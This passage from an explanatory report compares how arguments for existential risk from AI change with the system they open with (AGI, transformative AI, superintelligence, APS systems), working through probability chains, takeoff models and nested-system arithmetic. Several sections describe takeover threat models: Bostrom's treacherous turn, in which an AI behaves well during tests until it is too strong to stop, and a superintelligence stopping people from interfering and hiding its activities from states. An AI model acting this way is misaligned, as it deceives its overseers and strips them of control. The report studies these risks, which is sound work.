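| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
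| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave their lowest probability, 16%, to AGI meeting the price limit on running costs. They estimated that the human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. They thought the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and expected it to improve at most about a hundredfold within 15 years. AGI would therefore meet the limit only if its software needed far less computation than a brain.

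They admitted that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be small. They said such a product would be unfair if it ignored alternative routes to the same result or used ordinary probabilities where conditional ones belong, but they thought they had avoided both mistakes. Their steps don't assume a particular kind of algorithm, and they tried to picture a world that was already close to transformative AGI. In that world, people build chip factories much faster than they did in 2023, but the risks of regulation and war are also higher. For instance, Russia might lash out if it saw that the United States was about to make Russian exports and the Russian army worthless.

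Even if their arithmetic is fair, the definition accounts for much of the result. Three of the ten factors (low running costs, cheap robots and mass production of chips) concern price and scale rather than whether anyone can build a machine as intelligent as a person. Removing those three and leaving the rest unchanged raises the product from 0.4% to about 9%, just below the judges' range. This is a rough calculation, since the other factors might also change if the target were lower. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the term in its 2025 brief *AGI* for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level. That definition removes the robot factor, but removing it alone raises the product only to about 0.7%.

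Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insisted on price and scale because they inferred from the contest's wording that the organisers were worried about AI taking over the world's ordinary work in bulk. They divided existential threats from AGI into this group and another, in which a superintelligence performs some exceptional feat once, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. Cost doesn't matter in that second group, because something done only once doesn't need to be cheap.

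This inference is open to doubt, because the organisers had said they were interested in the existential threat from advanced AI in general. A catastrophe caused by an expensive AGI in 2040 would fall outside Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first step, so multiplying their 0.4% by any conditional probability would leave it out. They didn't claim otherwise. They expected important steps towards AGI by 2043, thought transformative AGI rather likely by 2100, and said that their argument was about one very high level of development and one early date.

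### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" came from thinking about which causes to prioritize. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) explains Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year. Karnofsky liked to compare causes by their highest imaginable impact, and the biggest changes he could think of in history were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so his rough definition compares AI's effect with theirs.

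He thought this left much to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. First, AI could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition. Second, it could do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages. Third, a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver. An economist could check the second condition before society had changed, but the other two depend on what ends up driving the transition.

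Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than AGI, HLMI or superintelligence. AI that generated scientific hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up research enough to transform the world while remaining worse than people at many other things. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, and said it was important to this view that there were many possible paths, not all of which required copying most of what human brains do. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead considered a single target with a long list of requirements. By then, Open Philanthropy had raised its own bar from AI that could do most jobs, or work accounting for half of all wages, to AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks.

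*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. This definition covers AGI, HLMI and superintelligence, and also collections of narrow systems. The paper acknowledged that so broad a term was a problem for forecasting, so it asked about several scenarios.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that writers were using the word for everything from changes already under way to an upheaval without precedent. They thought all the serious uses had one feature in common, which they called practically irreversible change. A change has this feature if, by the time it has happened, no motivated group has the knowledge and resources to undo it, however much it wants to. In a later version of the paper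 they distinguished three levels:

- Narrowly transformative AI would irreversibly change one important area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- Transformative AI would have effects across most of society, like electricity.
- Radically transformative AI would change the nature of civilisation, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's third level, so his 10% is not a probability for their middle level. If an argument opened with the middle level, it would be much easier to show that such AI will be built but harder to show that it will disempower people, since electricity, which is at that level, didn't. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant change on an extremely large scale, rather than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

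Forecasters also cannot extrapolate a social revolution directly from the price of computer chips. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, one of the forecasts that Carlsmith borrowed, links the two through the amount of computation needed to build transformative AI. Beckstead, who was extremely uncertain about that amount, spread his guess evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the computation a brain uses up to a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below what evolution used. He described Cotra's conclusion as similar but much more carefully considered. This approach forecasts an ability that would probably cause the revolution instead of the revolution itself, so the forecast is only as good as the assumption that AI with that ability would transform society.

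### The circularity problem

Carlsmith objected that "transformative AI" describes a result rather than a cause. Under Karnofsky's rough definition, any AI systems that permanently took control from nearly all humans would count as transformative, whatever else they could do, so any such takeover would make the first step of the argument true.

The circularity doesn't make the multiplication wrong. It means that the probability of the first step already contains the answer:

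$$P(\text{transformative AI}) = P(\text{takeover}) + P(\text{transformation without takeover})$$

Suppose a forecaster again considers 100 equally likely futures. In 30 of them, AI transforms the economy and nothing terrible happens. In 4, it transforms the economy and later takes over. In 6, a set of AI systems with a few dangerous skills takes over before the economy has changed much. On the rough definition, transformative AI arrives in all 40 of these futures. Ten of them end in catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe given that transformative AI arrives is 25%.

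She then learns of a safety technique that would prevent the 6 early takeovers. In those futures engineers still build the same machines on the same dates, but no upheaval follows, so her probability for transformative AI falls from 40% to 34%. The technique has lowered the estimate in her timeline step without changing when she expects anyone to build the machines, and someone who saw only the new figure might conclude that she expected slower progress.

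A writer can avoid this by using a standard that doesn't depend on the catastrophe, such as a rate of economic growth or Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages, but the argument then leaves out some catastrophes. With a growth standard, transformative AI arrives in 34 of the forecaster's original futures and catastrophe follows in 4 of those, but the argument leaves out the 6 early takeovers. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define transformative AI by its potential to cause irreversible change, so the first step can be true before any upheaval. But any AI that took over must have had that potential, so the first step is still true in every future with a takeover.

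Beckstead's definition of AGI explicitly has the same feature. He worried that entrants would look for AGI in statistics of economic output, where human extinction caused by AI might not show up as rapid growth. So he ruled that extinction, or a drastic loss of humanity's potential, "automatically counts". His definition of AGI is therefore partly a definition of transformative AI, and any AI takeover satisfies the first step of his argument. By contrast, the expensive AGI that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders excluded could destroy humanity without meeting their definition.

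### The case for defining AI by its effects

Carlsmith's objection is strongest for someone who wants to know how likely AI is to seize power. The breadth of the term "transformative AI" is an advantage for those who want to know about all the ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. Eric Drexler has described a future in which advanced AI consists of many specialised services rather than one general agent. The 2019 survey counted this as transformative AI, and most people who worry about the slow-rolling catastrophe in the MTAIR model would too. Karnofsky included a dramatic leap in surveillance as a possible case, depending on the details.

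Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that AI below their highest level might contribute to an existential catastrophe by worsening the risks from biotechnology or nuclear weapons. They think alignment research on very advanced systems wouldn't help much with that, and that the better response is to improve strategy and coordination. An argument whose second step is about alignment would leave out such cases, even if its first step included the AI involved. The 15% in Beckstead's contest similarly covers only loss of control, though he described the concentration of power in the hands of people with advanced AI as a second formidable problem.

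Transformative AI also suits planning, because governments have to prepare for AI's effects whatever kind of system produces them. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that works on AI scenarios, chose it as a milestone for this reason. It defines the term as AI that causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to affect all of society, and suggests that automating a large fraction of current tasks would be a sign that it has arrived. There is plenty of time for research if transformative AI is a century away, but the world may need drastic action at once if it is two years away. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a sudden jump to radically transformative AI is very unlikely. They think lesser transformations would probably come first, which would give some warning but might also make the later risks harder to manage.

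Anyone planning for transformative AI still has to decide which date to plan for. Convergence Analysis separates the development of transformative AI from its deployment and from the transformation of society. It expects the gaps to be short, citing an estimate that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months. But it thinks adoption is the wrong measure if the AI consists of powerful general agents, because the speed of change would then depend on the agents' goals and abilities. Its definition of transformative AI covers neither, and the team planned a separate post on whether transformative AI would be an agent.

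## What changes when the argument opens with superintelligence?

Authors who open with superintelligence define it by a very high standard of ability and leave its effects for later premises to establish, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms humans in nearly every domain and by a wide margin. The phrase "virtually all domains" excludes a program that only plays Go, and "greatly exceeds" excludes one that is only slightly better than the best expert in every domain. The definition is most naturally read as comparing the system with individual people, but a stronger version compares it with organisations or with civilisation as a whole.

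*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, adopts a version of the stronger variant. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Carlsmith had noted that a standard of this kind keeps moving because civilisation's abilities change. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. The report keeps the standard fixed by comparing an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them and finish perhaps ten times sooner.

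*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, also uses collective human expertise as the threshold for superintelligence. It compares even a minimal superintelligence to a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean each person individually or everyone working together. The difference matters because a system that outperforms the best individuals may still not outperform the best human organisations, as Carlsmith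 pointed out about APS systems.

### Bostrom's chain

Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a date. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs its central thesis as a claim about defaults: an explosion of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. The steps are roughly these:

1. Engineers build a superintelligence, perhaps after a burst of very rapid improvement.
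2. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so nobody can infer from the system's intelligence that it will care about people.
4. Some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis), so the system probably has reason to pursue them.
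5. Human bodies consist of usable matter, and people depend on many other resources that the system could use. It could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, illustrates the fourth step with a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. The system could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs, so even this harmless-sounding goal gives it a use for resources.

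The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. It removes one reason for comfort, but it doesn't establish how often engineers would end up with a system with dangerous goals. Bales and colleagues report a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that safety will depend on the goals future systems actually develop, and that human intentions and training methods will constrain those goals. Bales and colleagues recommend that authors on both sides pay more attention to which goals are likely.

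Engineers can test a system before they release it, but Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well during the tests so that people would release it. It would show its real aims only once it was too strong for anyone to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. On this argument, greater ability affects the alignment step as well as the disempowerment step, because a more capable system is better at passing tests it ought to fail. The argument also makes it hard to say what evidence from testing could reassure anyone, since a safe system and a dangerous one would both behave well.

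The second step of the chain depends on speed as well as ability. If ten laboratories reached superintelligence in the same month, none of the systems would have an obvious lead over the others. In an online discussion of this part of the book led by Katja Grace (2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one reader suggested that the United States had been close to a decisive advantage when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

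Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in the same discussion that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing to own, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

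### A conditional without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is artificial superintelligence, and they assume it is built with something like current techniques and the present understanding of AI.

The alignment step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends heavily on the condition about method. Today's AI models are neural networks with hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights. Training sets these weights, and researchers can't read a system's aims from them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that this kind of training will produce aims nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such aims would have no reason to keep people alive.

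*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, argues that such a system would next have reason to take away people's ability to interfere with it, for example by preventing them from detonating nuclear weapons near its expanding infrastructure. It would also have reason to stop other projects, including its own developer, from building a rival. Until it had finished, it would have an incentive to hide its activities from any state that might intervene.

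This argument doesn't require predicting when superintelligence will be built. In the two-line chain from the start of this report, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the second probability, that of catastrophe if superintelligence is built, is very high. They don't need to estimate the first, the probability that it is built. The forecaster who imagined 100 futures expected superintelligence in 40 of them and a catastrophe in 8 of those 40. If engineers in all 40 used something like current methods, Yudkowsky and Soares would expect catastrophe in nearly all of them. Someone who expected superintelligence in only 5 of the 100 futures could accept their claim just as readily.

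A conditional of this kind suits people who want a ban, because a ban on building something makes sense whether it is five years away or fifty. It is less useful for comparing AI with other risks, which requires the first probability too. Dates still matter somewhat, because the conditional doesn't cover a superintelligence built with very different techniques from current ones, and the later superintelligence arrives, the more chance researchers have had to replace current techniques.

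### What the definition settles

Carlsmith gave his disempowerment premise a probability of only 40%, partly because an APS system need not surpass humans in every strategic domain. A superintelligence, by definition, surpasses humans in virtually every domain, including strategy, persuasion and weapons research.

An argument that opens with superintelligence therefore assumes most of what the disempowerment step would otherwise have to prove. On the stronger definition it assumes even more, since the system can also outplan the best human organisations. The argument then depends mainly on the claims that such a system will arrive and that its builders will fail to align it. A critic who believes no machine could ever outmanoeuvre a modern state has to reject the first step, as with Cappelen and colleagues' "extremely powerful" AI.

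An argument that opens with superintelligence still needs a step from superior thinking to power, because the two are not the same. Carlsmith discusses a popular comparison in which humans are to superintelligent AI as chimpanzees are to humans. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, and some writers credit this to human intelligence. He finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species may also owe as much to accumulated culture and technology as to individual brains.

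Carlsmith rejected superintelligence as a starting point because groups of weaker systems might also take control. An argument that opens with superintelligence can also miss a possibility raised by Bales and colleagues, that people might hand over power voluntarily, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

### What the definition leaves open

Bostrom's definition refers to an "intellect", which need not be an agent. A machine that answered any question about politics or biology better than all the world's experts would arguably satisfy the definition, even if it had no objectives of its own and did nothing between questions. Bales and colleagues point out that the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses both assume that AI systems will have goals, and they treat this as a separate assumption that deserves more scrutiny. An author who opens with superintelligence has to introduce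 goals at a later step, as does one who opens with AGI.

How much agency the term "superintelligence" implies depends on what an author means by intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as skill at predicting and steering events. A system that is superhumanly good at steering events towards particular outcomes already behaves much like an agent with goals, so their version of superintelligence comes closer to including agency than Bostrom's does.

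The definition also doesn't cover what the system can act on. Betz's reconstruction has a separate premise that an early superintelligence has the cognitive and physical means to take control of any resources on earth. The definition supports only the cognitive half. A superintelligence on a sealed computer would still need a way to affect the world, and Genewein and colleagues say that the form and scale of an AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly. They also stress that even a system far beyond human intelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physical laws and the limits of computation would still constrain it.

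Defenders of the argument can reply that a superintelligence would be superhuman at gaining access. It could persuade its operators, break into other computers, or behave well until people connected it to everything they owned. These replies are plausible, but each adds a claim about what people will do.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Many forecasts are for human-level AI, while the arguments for the greatest danger are about superintelligence. An author who uses both needs a bridging step, the claim that superintelligence will follow human-level AI. In the forecaster's 100 futures, people built human-level AI in 80 and superintelligence in 40 of those, so her bridging step had a probability of 50%.

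The distance from AGI to superintelligence depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is still very far from outperforming tens of thousands of experts. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes a "full" AGI that already performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts, so much of the distance is covered before AGI is reached.

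Bales and colleagues set out two influential arguments that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence. In one of them, from 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human-level AI will lead to AI that surpasses most humans, which he called AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is far above human level. He relied on a "proportionality thesis", according to which an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine can design a slightly better designer than itself, the new machine can do the same, and so on. Chalmers allowed for "defeaters" that might interrupt this process, such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a human decision to stop it.

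Bostrom described the same process with a ratio:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it. As AI improves, it can supply more of the effort itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which it supplies most of the effort. After that, each gain in ability increases the effort available for the next, so he expects very rapid improvement unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

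Critics doubt that the proportionality thesis will hold. Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case, but they note that Chalmers only needs the thesis to hold for enough improvements to reach AI++.

Genewein and colleagues discuss four possible routes from AGI to ASI: making AGI larger, discovering a new approach to AI, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive self-improvement. They estimate that computing hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, that spending on it grows 2.5 times, and that algorithms become three times more efficient. Together these multiply the effective supply of computation by about ten a year. If that continued for a decade, the supply would grow ten-billion-fold, so people could run ten billion copies of an AI for every copy they can run today. A large enough collective of roughly human-level systems might then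 meet a definition of ASI that compares it with groups of experts, even if no single copy were brilliant.

### Takeoff by automated research

Takeoff is the course and speed of progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The most widely discussed mechanism is automated AI research, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems, which then help even more.

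*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as something a whole research organisation could do, with people, AI agents and automated tests all taking part. It doesn't have to be one program rewriting its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes that a process counts as recursive self-improvement only if the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps to produce the next. By that definition, AI that only helps with research isn't enough.

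Fast and slow versions differ in whether the doubling time shrinks. If ability doubles every year, growth is exponential. If the first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, growth is hyperbolic, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. No real process can follow that pattern forever, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to flatten the curve long before it becomes infinite. They say nobody yet knows when those frictions would take effect for AI research.

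Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when recursive self-improvement would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues even if the number of human researchers, the amount of training computation and other outside inputs stop growing. In their model, even fully automated research can slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last. An intelligence explosion therefore might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would.

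Their condition multiplies three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Whether AI research speeds itself up depends on the product of three terms. The first, the return to research, is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. The second is how much more effective research effort becomes when AI is more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before, but if it is below 1, the improvements shrink unless people keep adding inputs.

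Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third term at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The second term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

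Cunningham and colleagues' best estimate of the actual figure was 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that its models made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the loop appears to have been too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, so the recent return could be higher, and they think it has been rising.

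The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another 2026 estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% exceeds it. But if AI only doubled the engineers' productivity, the return is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

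Other evidence is similarly mixed. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark is forecasting automation, which in Cunningham and colleagues' model could happen without any self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues also argue against a fast takeoff on the grounds that finding and testing better algorithms may require ever larger experiments. Some improvements also have low limits. If software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, even a perfect researcher can only double its speed. Local opposition may matter too, since it led developers to cancel at least 20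 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A slow takeoff would not prevent superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues' condition concerns what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and so far companies have kept adding chips and staff. The speed of takeoff matters mainly for the later steps, as in the MTAIR model. In a slow takeoff, several groups would probably have similar systems, so the first would be less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Cunningham and colleagues warn that in a fast takeoff, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power.

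They also think an acceleration might be narrow. AI can improve quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while progress stays slow in fields where results are harder to check. Automated research might then produce a system far beyond any human at writing and breaking software but mediocre at politics. This would not be a superintelligence on any of the definitions above, so an argument that opened with superintelligence would leave out any catastrophe the system caused. It could still be an APS system if it made plans and understood power.

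## How does the choice of system move probability between the steps?

The forecaster who imagined 100 equally likely futures placed all 8 of her catastrophes among the 40 futures with superintelligence. Suppose she decides that catastrophe also occurs in 2 futures where human-level AI takes control and nobody ever builds anything more capable. She still expects human-level AI in 80 futures and superintelligence in 40 of those, but she now expects catastrophe in 10.

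If she opens her argument with human-level AI, she multiplies its 80% probability by a 12.5% chance of catastrophe given human-level AI (10 in 80) and gets 10%. If she opens with superintelligence, she multiplies its 40% probability by a 20% chance of catastrophe given superintelligence (8 in 40) and gets 8%. Her view of the future is the same in both cases, but the second argument has a much lower probability in its first step and a higher one in its second. Its total is 2 points lower because it leaves out catastrophes that happen without superintelligence.

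### The rule for nested systems

Call the weaker kind of system W and the stronger kind S, and suppose that anything that counts as S also counts as W. Every future with an S by 2070 then has a W by 2070 too, so S can't be likelier than W by the same date. (Superintelligence by 2100 could still be likelier than human-level AI by 2040.) The risk given W follows from the risks in two groups of futures:

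$$P(C \mid W) = P(S \mid W) \times P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S \mid W) \times P(C \mid W, \text{not } S)$$

Here C is the catastrophe. P(S | W) is the chance that people build the stronger system by the date, given that they build the weaker one, and P(not S | W) is the chance that they stop short of it. P(C | S) is the risk in futures with the stronger system, and the last term is the risk in futures with only the weaker one. With the forecaster's numbers:

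$$0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$$

The risk given W is therefore an average of the risk given S and the risk given only W, weighted by how common each group is. It is lower than the risk given S whenever futures with S are more dangerous than futures with only W. Most authors expect that, since a more capable system is harder to stop, but it isn't guaranteed. A world may reach superintelligence because it first got through a period of human-level AI without losing control. If 12 of the forecaster's 40 futures with only human-level AI ended in catastrophe, instead of 2, the risk given human-level AI would be 20 in 80, or 25%, while the risk given superintelligence would still be 20%.

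Moving to a stronger system also can't raise the conditional risk by a larger factor than P(W) ÷ P(S). The forecaster has only 10 catastrophes in total, so even if all of them involved superintelligence, the risk given superintelligence would be 10 in 40, or 25%. That is twice her 12.5% risk given human-level AI, because she thinks human-level AI is twice as likely as superintelligence.

The formula doesn't determine which of the later steps grows. Suppose the forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a 25% chance of being misaligned and that misaligned human-level AI has a 50% chance of taking control, which gives her 12.5%. She could reach 20% for superintelligence by raising only the disempowerment step, to 80%. She could also reach it by raising only the alignment step, to 40%, perhaps because she expects more capable systems to fool their testers.

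An author who starts from a forecast for human-level AI and adds a step from there to superintelligence gets 80% × 50% × 20%, or 8%. The argument is still about superintelligence, although its first line is about human-level AI, and it leaves out the same 2 catastrophes.

### A disagreement with two opening systems

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimated the steps of Carlsmith's argument with "Scary systems" in mind instead of APS systems. Scary systems can reason deeply enough to develop technologies such as nanomachines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* he gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the short version in Carlsmith's appendix, which multiply to 77%. Carlsmith's own figures were 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares acknowledged that considering a different kind of system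 might affect how much of the disagreement falls on each of the last two steps.

The rule for nested systems limits how much of the disagreement the substitution can explain. If every Scary system is also an APS system, Soares has to give APS systems a probability of at least 85% by 2070, which is at least 20 points above Carlsmith's figure for the first step. His 77% total also falls entirely in futures with APS systems, so his risk given APS systems is 77% if he is certain that they will arrive and higher if he isn't. Carlsmith's is 35% × 20%, or 7%, and the change of definition can't explain that difference.

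Neither concept fits exactly inside the other, though. Soares thinks planning is a much weaker condition than Carlsmith does, and he doesn't think strategic awareness matters much, although he expects the systems that would kill people to have it. He also meant "AI systems" to suggest an alien mind rather than an extension of a human's will. In a reply published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith said he wouldn't put that into the definition because he wanted to leave open whether the systems would be aligned once people could build them. A perfect butler that makes plans with strategic awareness is an APS system under Carlsmith's definition.

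If a definition covers only systems that don't do what people want, the probability of the first step already accounts for misalignment. Multiplying by a separate probability of misalignment then counts it twice and makes the total too low.

### When the kinds don't nest

An APS system can be a superintelligence, but it may instead be superhuman only at hacking. A superintelligence that answers questions without pursuing any objective is not an APS system.

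Suppose that 6 of the forecaster's 40 futures with superintelligence contain only answerers without objectives, and no APS systems. The other 34 contain APS systems, and so do 30 futures without superintelligence. If all 10 catastrophes happen in those 64 futures, the risk given APS systems is 10 in 64, or about 16%. To convert a risk estimate for one kind of system into an estimate for the other, she needs to know that 34 futures contain both kinds, as well as the separate probabilities of 64% and 40%. If superintelligences were always APS systems, all 40 futures with superintelligence would contain both. The formula must also use P(C | W, S), the risk in futures that contain both kinds, instead of P(C | S).

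The overlap also depends on whether the first step is that people will build a system or only that they could. Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will be possible and affordable. A society with a superintelligent answerer could probably build a planner too, perhaps by asking the answerer how to do it. So his first premise may be true even in the 6 futures without APS systems, and his premise about incentives fails there instead.

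It also isn't always clear which of two concepts is stronger. Carlsmith meant his capability condition to be a low bar, but *AI probability trees Joe Carlsmith 2022*, a LessWrong post, calls APS systems much more advanced than the AGI in a Metaculus forecast. To count as AGI in that forecast, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test (in which judges try to tell the machine from a person), score 90% on an expert task set and an interview dataset, and have general robotic ability. The post's comparison is fair for skills such as research and strategy, where an APS system has to beat the best humans. But an APS system doesn't need a robot body, so a program that was superhuman at hacking could qualify as APS long before any system passed the Metaculus test.

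An argument that opens with transformative AI, under the rough definition, leaves out no takeovers because of the circularity described earlier. Hadshar's argument, which opens with systems capable enough to pose an existential risk, also leaves out none. The drawback is that estimating the probability of her first step requires judging how much skill is dangerous as well as forecasting skill.

Deadlines can affect the comparison even when one kind of system is a subset of the other. Carlsmith's premises all have the same 2070 deadline, so APS systems that first became feasible in 2069 would have only a year to cause a catastrophe that counts. Stronger systems tend to arrive later, so the same deadline excludes more of their risk. Carlsmith notes that his figures would be higher for a later date. But a later arrival also leaves more time to prepare, and when Carlsmith asked Soares about AGI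 after 2070, Soares said he would give humanity much better odds.

A forecaster's estimates may also exclude different futures. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, estimated the chance of an AI takeover "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe" and the chance of transformative AI barring an earlier catastrophe. Dividing the first estimate by the second would not give the risk of takeover given transformative AI, because the two exclude different futures and the first is not limited to futures with transformative AI.

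### Splitting and merging steps

Choosing a different opening system usually also changes the number of later steps. People may give a long argument a different total probability than a short one, even though multiplying the conditional probabilities should in principle give the same total however finely an author divides the argument.

Yudkowsky calls one version of this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. In his account, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), people don't update enough when they imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough steps. Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver that divided Donald Trump's path to the nomination into six stages.

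Small errors are enough to produce the effect. Suppose the correct probability of catastrophe given superintelligence is 20%, and the forecaster estimates every step at nine-tenths of its correct probability. If she estimates the 20% in one step, she gets 18%. If she splits it into four steps, she gets about 13%, and with ten steps she gets about 7%.

Soares criticised Carlsmith's report on the grounds that if someone tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the answer drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares then tested himself by quickly estimating the six premises at 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. These multiply to about 69%, 8 points below his 77% for the three-step version, even though he gave two of the premises 100%, which is equivalent to leaving them out.

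Soares also doubted that Carlsmith's premises about a trillion dollars of damage and about permanent disempowerment are separate. He thought few systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to disempower humanity permanently. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and was considering a higher probability for disempowerment given damage on that scale. How useful it is to separate the premises depends partly on which system the argument opens with. A system that is superhuman only at hacking might do a trillion dollars of damage but be unable to go further, while it is harder to see why a hostile superintelligence would stop there. An argument that opens with superintelligence can therefore merge the two premises and lose little.

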